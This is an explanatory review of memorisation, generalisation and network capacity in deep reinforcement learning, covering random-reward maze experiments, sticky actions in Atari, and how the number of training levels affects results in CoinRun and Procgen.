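# Memorisation and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning, and the Role of Network Capacity

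## What agents learn, how they are tested, and what capacity means

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, Go and StarCraft, and to control robots. A trained program can score well because it has stored what to do in each situation it met, or because it has learned features and rules that also work in new situations. Its training score can be the same either way, so researchers need a separate test to tell the two apart. The size of the network also matters, since a larger network has more room to store things. The usual word for this is "capacity", but the term has at least three meanings in the research literature, and an increase in capacity in one sense does not always bring an increase in the others.

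### Agents, returns and learning rules

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a single number called the reward. The state is the full situation that determines what can happen next, and the observation often reveals only part of it. An agent in a maze, for example, may see only what is in front of it. Murphy points out in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the same view of a door can belong to several places that each call for a different move.

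The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities, or computes value estimates from which the choice of action follows. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

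The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains a little by reaching the reward sooner. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Similarly, $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

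An agent could estimate values by playing every episode to its end and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step it moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Murphy works through a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. The first successful episode raises the value of the right move in the last state to 1. The second raises the state before it to 0.9, and only the third brings the first state up to 0.81. News of the reward travels backwards one state at a time. When a neural network holds the estimates, training minimises the squared TD error instead, which Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing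 Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\ell_{TD}(\theta) = \big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1}, a') - Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)\big)^2$$

The parameters $\bar\theta$ belong to a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through values and adjust the policy itself. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then applies

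$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually an estimate of the state's value, so the update makes an action more likely if its return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by using TD learning to train a value estimate, which the policy gradient then uses.

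### Levels and the generalisation gap

For a long time researchers in this field tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in, which cannot reveal memorisation. Detecting it requires many versions of one environment, like the levels of a video game. A level is one instance of an environment, such as one maze layout, and is usually generated from a random seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and the seed does not change within an episode. The experimenter trains the agent on some seeds and keeps others back to generate held-out levels, which the agent never sees in training. In Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then measure performance on the full distribution of levels, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*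 (2021).

Write $R_i(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ on level $i$, $T$ for the set of training levels and $H$ for the set of held-out levels. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} R_i(\pi) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} R_j(\pi)$$

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment using this split in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained actor-critic agents on small grid mazes while a separate process repeatedly fetched the latest network and ran it on the held-out mazes, sending nothing back to the learner. This produced a training curve and a test curve for the same agent, which was routine in the rest of machine learning but not in this field at the time. Training reward reached its maximum in every case, while test reward ranged from good to very bad.

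This is generalisation across levels. An agent must also generalise between states within a single level, because it will rarely see exactly the same image twice. An agent can be good at one kind of generalisation and poor at the other.

### Two agents in ten mazes

Suppose there are ten training mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within a time limit and 0 otherwise. One agent recognises each maze from its first image and plays back a stored list of moves for it. When it meets an unfamiliar maze, it plays the list for whichever training maze looks most similar. The other agent follows a single rule: go to the visible goal. The layouts are open enough for the rule to work. A third policy moves at random, for comparison. With invented but plausible numbers, the results look like this:

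| Policy | Training return | Held-out return | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of moves for each maze | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Go to the visible goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random moves | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Training returns do not distinguish the first two agents, and further training on the same ten mazes would not either. The gap alone is a poor score because a random policy, which is equally bad everywhere, has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues point out this weakness and recommend held-out performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. A sensible report therefore gives the training and held-out returns together with the random floor, which is the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels, run with the same code. The list-playing agent's return of 0.08 on new mazes is barely above the random floor of 0.07.

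A real search program named Brute worked much like the list-playing agent. Atari games in their original form are deterministic, so a fixed sequence of button presses always has the same outcome. Brute optimised such sequences without looking at the screen. According to Zhang and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari games.

Real agents also mix the two strategies, so memorisation is a matter of degree. Suppose a wall blocks the direct path in two of the ten training mazes, and an agent has learned the goal rule and memorised a detour for each of those two. Its training return is still 1.00. If a fifth of new mazes have such a wall and neither detour works in any of them, its held-out return is 0.80.

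Memorisation here means success that depends on information specific to particular training levels or examples and so does not carry over to new ones. Researchers usually infer it from a high training return and a low held-out return. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for one of its baselines, an agent without a learned model of its environment. The agent did well on 50 training tasks and badly on new ones, which the paper interprets as probable memorisation. This is uncertain because a gap can also appear when the held-out levels happen to be harder or their rewards are on a different scale.

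### Three meanings of capacity

A network's size is its number of trainable parameters, which depends on its width and depth. It is easy to count and does not change during training.

Storage capacity is the number of bits about its training data that a network can hold. The list-playing agent has four possible moves, so each move takes 2 bits. Ten lists of 20 moves therefore take 400 bits, not counting what the agent needs to recognise the mazes, and lists for ten thousand mazes take 400,000. The goal rule takes the same small number of bits however many mazes there are. Experimenters measure storage capacity by training a network on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, so the network must have stored whatever it gets right beyond chance. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that GPT-style language models can hold about 3.6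 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 in a different set-up, so storage capacity is not a fixed multiple of network size.

Target-fitting capacity concerns what a network can still learn from where it now stands. Lyle and colleagues define it through an error:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big], \qquad \theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f)$$

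To measure the capacity of a network $g$ with current parameters $\theta_0$, the optimiser $\mathcal{O}$ trains it on a new target function $f$ for a fixed number of updates, using inputs from the distribution $P_X$. $C$ is the squared error that remains, averaged over inputs and over many such targets, so a lower $C$ means more capacity. For Atari agents, they saved the network at several points in training, used the outputs of freshly initialised networks as targets, and allowed 50,000 updates. Capacity loss is a decline during training in the network's ability to fit new targets. The measure depends on the number of updates and the kind of target, and they note that "different choices result in different notions of capacity". Feature rank, a proxy that takes less computation, estimates how many independent directions the network's last hidden layer still uses.

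Two networks with the same architecture, and so the same number of parameters, can compute the same function yet differ in how readily they learn something new. Suppose both output zero for every input. In one, the final-layer weights are zero, and a few updates will change that. In the other, the hidden units are all stuck at zero, so almost no gradient reaches the weights behind them, and the network cannot readily learn.

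Much apparent disagreement about capacity comes from confusing these meanings, and a claim about capacity is hard to test unless it specifies which one. For example, sparse-reward tasks are said both to need little capacity, because a reward that is almost always zero carries few bits, and to exhaust an agent's capacity. The first claim is about storage and the second is about target fitting, so both can hold for the same network. The distinction also matters for the old worry that large networks memorise because they have too much capacity, since shrinking a network to limit storage may damage its ability to keep learning. In one experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 successive random target functions over 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The small networks lost the most ability to fit new targets, while networks of around a million parameters got better at it.

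### The precedent from supervised learning

The idea that one network can both memorise and generalise comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to match fixed labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image network of about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, with no change to its training settings. It scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. The same network trained on the true labels, also without regularisation (added measures against overfitting), reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels for $n$ examples of dimension $d$, which comes to roughly 103,000 parameters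 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network in the experiment had sixteen times that many, so it could have memorised the real task outright, but it mostly did not. This weakens the classical explanation that a model generalises because it is too simple to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point, arguing that a simple class of models should have had a high training error on random labels, which these networks did not.

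Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels. By the end, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, each network grew more confident as training went on, but they disagreed with one another more and more. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and unseen images. Similarly, agents that had learned the goal rule would all head the same way in a new maze, while agents with stored lists would go different ways depending on how each happened to match new images to old ones.

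### What changes in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning the dataset stays fixed during training, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by following its policy. An agent that always turns left at the first junction learns nothing about the corridor on the right, and the mix of states it visits shifts as its policy improves. A bad result on held-out levels may therefore come from poor exploration rather than memorisation.

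The targets move as well. The TD loss contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so every improvement in the estimates changes what the network should predict. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail", and the slower copy $\bar\theta$ reduces this problem without removing it. Lyle (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, says that the properties that help a network generalise in supervised learning can also make TD learning diverge. Target-fitting capacity matters for an agent because it has to fit a long series of targets, whereas a network that fits one fixed set of labels has little need to remain adaptable afterwards.

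A sparse reward is zero on almost every step and often arrives only at the end of a successful episode. Until the agent first succeeds, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a TD error of exactly zero ($0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0$), so its loss is already minimal even though it has learned nothing about how to act.

Agents might have too much to memorise, because their networks tend to be smaller than those in supervised learning and even a few levels contain a very large number of distinct states. Zhang and colleagues raised this possibility in their maze study and tested it by making the rewards in the training mazes random.

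## Testing memorisation with random rewards

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of random rewards from the random-label experiment in image classification. If rewards are assigned to objects at random, an agent that still collects the right objects must have memorised which ones they are.

### The mazes and the agent

Each maze is a grid containing two diamonds, a bomb, a lightning bolt and a key. Each diamond gives a reward of 1, the bomb and the lightning bolt each give -1, and the key gives 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent also receives -1 if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and -0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is therefore 2.1. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares. The medium mazes are 13 by 13 with eight single-block obstacles, and the hardest are the same size with internal walls that form tunnels.

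The agent observes the whole maze as an image, with walls, objects and its own position in separate layers. It can move in four directions or stay put. Zhang and colleagues trained it with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of the agent play at the same time and send their updates to one shared network. They used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training levels. Four copies played the training levels, and a fifth copy played the held-out levels.

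For each setting, they ran 20 training jobs with different network designs and learning rates, and reported the ones with the highest training returns. Selecting the best runs makes sense for testing how much agents can memorise, but it hides how often training fails.

### Flipping the rewards

In the randomised version, the reward of each object in each training level flips sign independently with probability $p$. The level's seed fixes the flips, so an agent that returns to a level finds the same rewards. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and discarded any level in which every object had become harmful. The held-out levels kept their original rewards.

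At $p = 0.5$ a diamond is as likely as a bomb to lose the agent a point, and the agent cannot tell from the diamond's appearance or position whether it will. An agent that has stored no information about the level can do little better than fetch the key and avoid the timeout, which gives a return near zero. A training return well above that can only come from memorisation.

A higher $p$ would make the test worse. At $p = 1$ every sign flips, so the rule "collect bombs, avoid diamonds" works in every level. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) makes the same point about image labels, that a random label must sometimes equal the true one. Otherwise, the image still carries information about its label, which is never the true class.

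The flips also have to stay fixed, because if they changed on every visit, the network would have nothing to memorise. Researchers have since run that different experiment, with changing flips, on language models.

### How much the agents stored

With 10 training levels, agents reached nearly the maximum training return in all three kinds of maze, however random the rewards. The averages for the best three convolutional agents in the empty rooms show what happened as the number of levels grew:

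| Training levels | True rewards, training | True rewards, held-out | Random signs ($p = 0.5$), training | Random signs ($p = 0.5$), held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 training levels, randomising the reward signs barely reduced these agents' training return. With 10,000, their return fell well short of the maximum, especially in the tunnel mazes. Even there, the training return under heavy noise stayed clearly above that of an untrained agent, which Zhang and colleagues expected to be negative because of the timeout penalty. They did not report a measured return for an untrained agent, which would have made the weaker results easier to judge.

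They interpret the shortfall as the network running out of capacity. The signs alone take up only about 50,000 bits for 10,000 levels with five objects each, but the network must also recognise every level and find its way around it. Larger convolutional networks raised the training return at 10,000 levels from 1.2 to 1.6, so size was at least part of the problem, and training may have been another part. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "effective capacity" for the set of functions that a network can reach with a given training procedure, which may be smaller than the set it could represent. For the same reason, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the largest amount a network stored in its random-label runs as an achieved value, not an upper limit.

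Image classifiers show a similar dependence on the amount of data. Attri and Guth varied the width of their networks and the number of images with random labels. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to memorise the labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so ten times as many images needed about two and a half times the width.

### Why a larger memory did not hurt generalisation

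With true rewards, a diamond is worth the same wherever it is. A convolutional network suits this regularity because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so it must learn about a diamond in the corner separately from one in the middle. Such preferences, which a learning method has before it sees any data, are called its inductive bias. Random flips destroy the regularity because an object's value then depends on the whole layout that identifies the level.

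Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of network in the empty rooms, and added a group of larger convolutional networks with up to 512 channels per layer (the ordinary ones had at most 64):

| Network | True rewards, held-out: 100 levels | True rewards, held-out: 1,000 levels | True rewards, held-out: 10,000 levels | Random signs, training: 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
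| Convolutional | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Larger convolutional | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The larger convolutional networks memorised more levels with random rewards than any other group, and did at least as well as any other on new mazes with true rewards. This fits poorly with the idea that spare capacity causes memorisation. A network's bias, meaning what its structure makes easy to learn, seems to matter more. The comparison is coarse, though. The difference of 0.1 between fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks on random signs is small for an average of three selected runs, and the "larger" group also included two of the small designs. Zhang and colleagues had no formal measure of how well a network's bias matches a task, and left finding one as an open problem.

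### The Brute and deterministic Atari games

Before researchers routinely held back levels for testing, they tried to expose agents that replay a memorised list of moves by adding randomness to the game. The Atari 2600 console had no built-in source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games advanced a number generator once per frame during the title screen, so the randomness came from how long a human player took to press start. A program that starts at the same frame every time gets an identical game.

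*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Brute exploits deterministic games. It builds a tree whose nodes are complete histories of play, and it needs to try each action only once at a node to learn the result. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far, then replays it, occasionally inserting a random action to look for something better. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015) reports the Brute's winning record against learning methods on Atari.

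Hausknecht and Stone looked for a kind of randomness that would derail a memorising agent without affecting others. They tested two agents on 61 games, one evolved on fully deterministic games and the other evolved with occasional random actions. Waiting for a random number of frames at the start disturbed the memorising agent but also considerably harmed the other agent. Replacing one action in 200 with a random one was enough to derail the memorising agent. Repeating the last action at random moments was equally effective against it and hardly affected the other agent.

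Machado and colleagues turned this last method into a standard called sticky actions. If the agent chooses $a_t$ at step $t$, the environment executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They recommended a stickiness $\varsigma$ of 0.25. A list of 50 moves in which each differs from the one before then has less than one chance in a million of coming through intact. They tested the Brute and DQN (deep Q-network, a TD method that reads the screen) on five games, with 50 million frames of training for each:

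| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In this comparison, the Brute won only two of the five games even without sticky actions. With them, its scores collapsed in all five games, while DQN's barely changed. The Brute's success therefore depended on the game and on how it was evaluated. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but DQN's successor Rainbow still outscored DQN.

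Random starts are the older alternative. The evaluator either makes the agent wait for a random number of steps or lets it take over partway through a recorded human game. *Go-Explore* (2019) explains that a short wait moves the hazards in most Atari games, so a fixed list of moves fails. The game is deterministic after the random start, however. Machado and colleagues add that waiting has no effect in Freeway and that methods like the Brute still perform well under either kind of random start. Go-Explore first finds a good fixed sequence in the deterministic game, then trains a network to reproduce the result under randomness. Its follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), uses both random waiting and sticky actions for all its reported Atari scores.

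### The same tests in the mazes

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods in their mazes, where they could check the results independently against held-out levels. For random starts, they left a level's walls and objects in place and put the agent on a random square.

They first used the methods during training, to see whether randomness would prevent memorisation. In the empty rooms, random starts improved held-out returns a little, but agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions, alone or with random starts, gave much the same result. In the mazes with obstacles, the combination made large numbers of random levels harder to fit, but in the tunnel mazes training returns hardly changed and a large gap between training and held-out returns remained. Standard remedies did similarly poorly in image classification. Zhang and colleagues found that an image network trained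 with regularisers still fitted about 90% of the random labels on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million pictures.

They then trained agents without any added randomness and replayed the training levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. Agents that failed on held-out mazes still scored highly in these tests. Raising the stickiness did not make memorisation easier to detect. One agent trained on only 10 levels still collected the full reward in a training maze at a stickiness of 0.99, when the environment almost always executed the choice from the step before. The best move is usually the same in neighbouring squares, so a choice that is one step out of date still tends to lead towards the goal.

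In this version of sticky actions, a delay lasts one step at most if the agent keeps repeating its new choice. A second version repeats the action that the environment last executed, so an old action can persist for many steps. This second version fits Machado and colleagues' account of the delays better than their own formula does. Zhang and colleagues tested it too. With stickiness at 0.99, every agent failed, including those that generalised well. At each stickiness setting, agents with 10 training levels scored almost the same as those with 10,000, so neither version could be used to distinguish the two groups.

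The paths of individual agents help to explain why, although Zhang and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. An agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes hovered around its starting corner in a new maze until time ran out. Sticky actions pushed it off its route several times in a training maze, but it recovered each time, probably because it had passed through those squares during training. A random start exposed the weakness that sticky actions had missed. When the agent started the same maze from an unfamiliar square, it got stuck in a corner for the entire episode.

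Another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, could find its way from any starting square. In a maze where the diamonds were harmful, it went straight for the two objects that had become valuable. It had learned the general skill of navigation and combined it with memorised facts about each level. Random starts could not reveal this memorisation, because the agent could still see the layout that identified the level. Adding randomness tests whether an agent responds to its current state, which the Brute does not do, but it does not test whether those responses carry over to another level. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended separate training and test levels even for noisy environments. OpenAI later built this separation into CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

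### Random rewards in continuous control

In robot control and similar tasks, the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, and there are no objects whose rewards an experimenter could flip. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) instead divided the range of one such quantity into three bins. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they used the pole's angle. Each bin had probability $p_{\text{rand}}$ of receiving a random multiplier between −1 and 1, which scaled every reward the agent earned there. Each seed had its own fixed set of multipliers.

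With one training seed, agents learned the random rewards in Cartpole and in Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball at a target. With 100 seeds, they mostly ignored the randomness and learned the true reward. In Cartpole, they did so until $p_{\text{rand}}$ reached 1, when performance collapsed. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorise the random rewards of 100 seeds.

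Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the Cartpole result. With 100 seeds and three bins per seed, there were only 300 multipliers to memorise, and the network's 512-unit hidden layers gave it hundreds of thousands of weights. A more plausible explanation is that the agent could not tell which seed it was playing. It observed only the position and speed of the cart and of the pole, and similar values occur under every seed. In the mazes, the layout identifies the level at every step. A random-reward test can measure memory only if the agent can identify the seed or level from its observations. The paper acknowledges another weakness of Cartpole in a footnote. Almost any positive reward encourages the agent to keep the pole up, so an agent with random rewards can score well on the original task by accident.

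Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's experiment with handwritten digits avoids both problems. The agent starts in the middle of a covered picture, uncovers a small square with each move, and earns a reward of 1 when it names the digit correctly. When 10,000 pictures were given random labels, agents reached perfect training performance but failed on new pictures. The researchers had to switch to a larger network, the 18-layer ResNet-18, to reach perfect training performance. In this experiment, the agent can tell each picture from the others by its content, and network size did limit how much it could memorise.

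They also added random errors to the observations in Thrower to test whether noise reveals poor generalisation. On held-out seeds, the highest noise level lowered the score of an agent trained on one seed from −99 to −115, and that of an agent trained on 100 seeds from −50 to −94. The agent that generalised better lost more, perhaps because the other agent's score was already low. Sensitivity to noise was no better at revealing poor generalisation here than sticky actions were in the mazes.

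### Being able to memorise and actually doing so

Some engineers now use memorisation to check that training works at all. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training language-model agents to fix software, ran two public training systems for many passes over 160 solvable tasks. The premise was that a system that cannot memorise a small set is unlikely to succeed on a large one. Both systems reached about 70% and then became unstable. The fault was in the training systems, so a larger model or more data would not have fixed it.

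The random-reward test cannot show whether an agent memorises when a simple rule is available, because it removes the rule. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences in how image networks learn real and random data. They trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for one pass over the data, and recorded which examples it got wrong. With real digits, some examples were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, which is consistent with the network first learning patterns that fit some examples better than others. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Well-tuned regularisation also made random data harder to fit but did not reduce accuracy on real data, which suggests that the network handles the two differently.

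Networks may not memorise each example independently, the way a table stores entries. Attri and Guth found that a wide network needed fewer passes over each image to memorise random labels when there were more images. Adding entries to a table would not make the others easier to store. Arpit and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on digits, where more noise examples meant more passes, so the effect depends on the set-up.

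These experiments used image classifiers, and the mazes with true rewards provide more direct evidence about agents. The rule "collect diamonds and avoid bombs" held in every maze, whether the agent trained on 10 levels or 10,000. In the empty rooms, agents trained on 10 levels failed to apply the rule in new mazes, while agents trained on 10,000 succeeded.

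## How the number of training levels affects generalisation

Agents needed more training levels in the harder mazes. Zhang and colleagues report that in the tunnel mazes, held-out scores came close to training scores only with more than 1,000 levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in finer steps with OpenAI's platform game CoinRun.

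### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. An episode ends if the character touches an obstacle and dies, or when time runs out after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so the average return measures the share of levels solved. For each level, the generator randomly picks one of three difficulty settings, which affect the level's length and number of obstacles.

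Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. Eight training sets contained between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. The researchers ran everything five times with freshly drawn levels, and they compared two networks. The Nature network has three convolutional layers and comes from early work on Atari. The IMPALA network is deeper, with shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

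| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, held-out | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

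Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them and about two-thirds of new levels. If agents play levels at the same rate as in the run with unbounded levels, an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each one about 125 times. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That description fits the Nature network, whose success rate was 12 percentage points higher on training levels than on new ones at 4,000 levels, and 1.7 points higher at 16,000. It fits the IMPALA network less well, because that network's gap was below 2 points at 4,000 levels and smaller than the variation between runs at 16,000.

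### Better networks and regularisation

The Nature network needed 8,000 training levels to reach the held-out score that the IMPALA network reached with 1,000. When trained on only 100 levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels, so the better network helped only when the training set had enough variety. A larger IMPALA network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better than the original IMPALA network, both with 500 training levels and with an unbounded supply. Increasing the size further brought diminishing returns. The Nature and IMPALA networks differ in design as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding parameters.

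The researchers then tried standard remedies for overfitting on IMPALA agents with 500 training levels. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, noticeably narrowed the gap. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed it less. Held-out scores also rose with data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, and with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch. Combining L2, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address similar causes.

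Adding randomness helped more than any of these remedies. One method gave the agent's action at each step a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The other increased the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The two methods gave similar improvements, but neither combined well with the other remedies, and the researchers could not identify why. The runs with added randomness lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as the L2 runs, so the ranking is rough.

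### When more levels raise the training return

In supervised learning, a network usually fits its training set less well as the set grows, because it has more examples to fit. The Nature agents in CoinRun mostly followed this pattern. In a harder variant called CoinRun-Platforms, agents did not. Several coins lie scattered across platforms, each worth 1, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agent has to search the level while avoiding monsters, so Cobbe and colleagues added a memory to the IMPALA network and trained it for 2 billion steps:

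| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the training return falls at first, because memorising the whole set becomes harder. From 1,600 levels onwards it rises. By then the gap between training and test return is small, so most of the return comes from skills that also work in new levels.

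Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some levels happen to be much easier than others, and what the agent learns in them helps it with the harder ones. A larger set has no higher share of easy levels, but it probably stops the agent from memorising them, so the agent has to learn skills that carry over. Supervised learning depends less on easy examples because every example comes with its answer, whereas an agent that never reaches a coin in a hard level gets no reward to learn from.

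The number of levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones varied widely between games. In a third environment, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 by 9 squares around it. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99% of them and 87% of new mazes. The gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended these experiments to the 16 games of Procgen. One is a harder version of CoinRun that no longer displays the character's speed on the screen. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem behind locked doors, and in BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. All the games use the same 15 actions and small colour images. The generator varies layouts, backgrounds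 and the timing of enemies.

Each Procgen game has an easy and a hard setting. The standard protocol uses 200 training levels for the easy setting. The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps, and needs about eight times as much computing power. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation starts to appear. Procgen is still used, for example to test a new TD method in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

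To average scores across games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable return, and $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun this blind agent earned 5 out of a possible 10. If a blind agent also earned half the possible return in the original CoinRun, agents that solved 67% of new levels would have closed only about a third of the gap between a blind agent and a perfect one.

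In experiments with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training return.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the training levels in a fixed order, as many Atari games do. The agent moved on to the next level when it finished one, and the episode ended if it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general. Agents could in principle have met any number of levels during training, but they rarely got past the twentieth.

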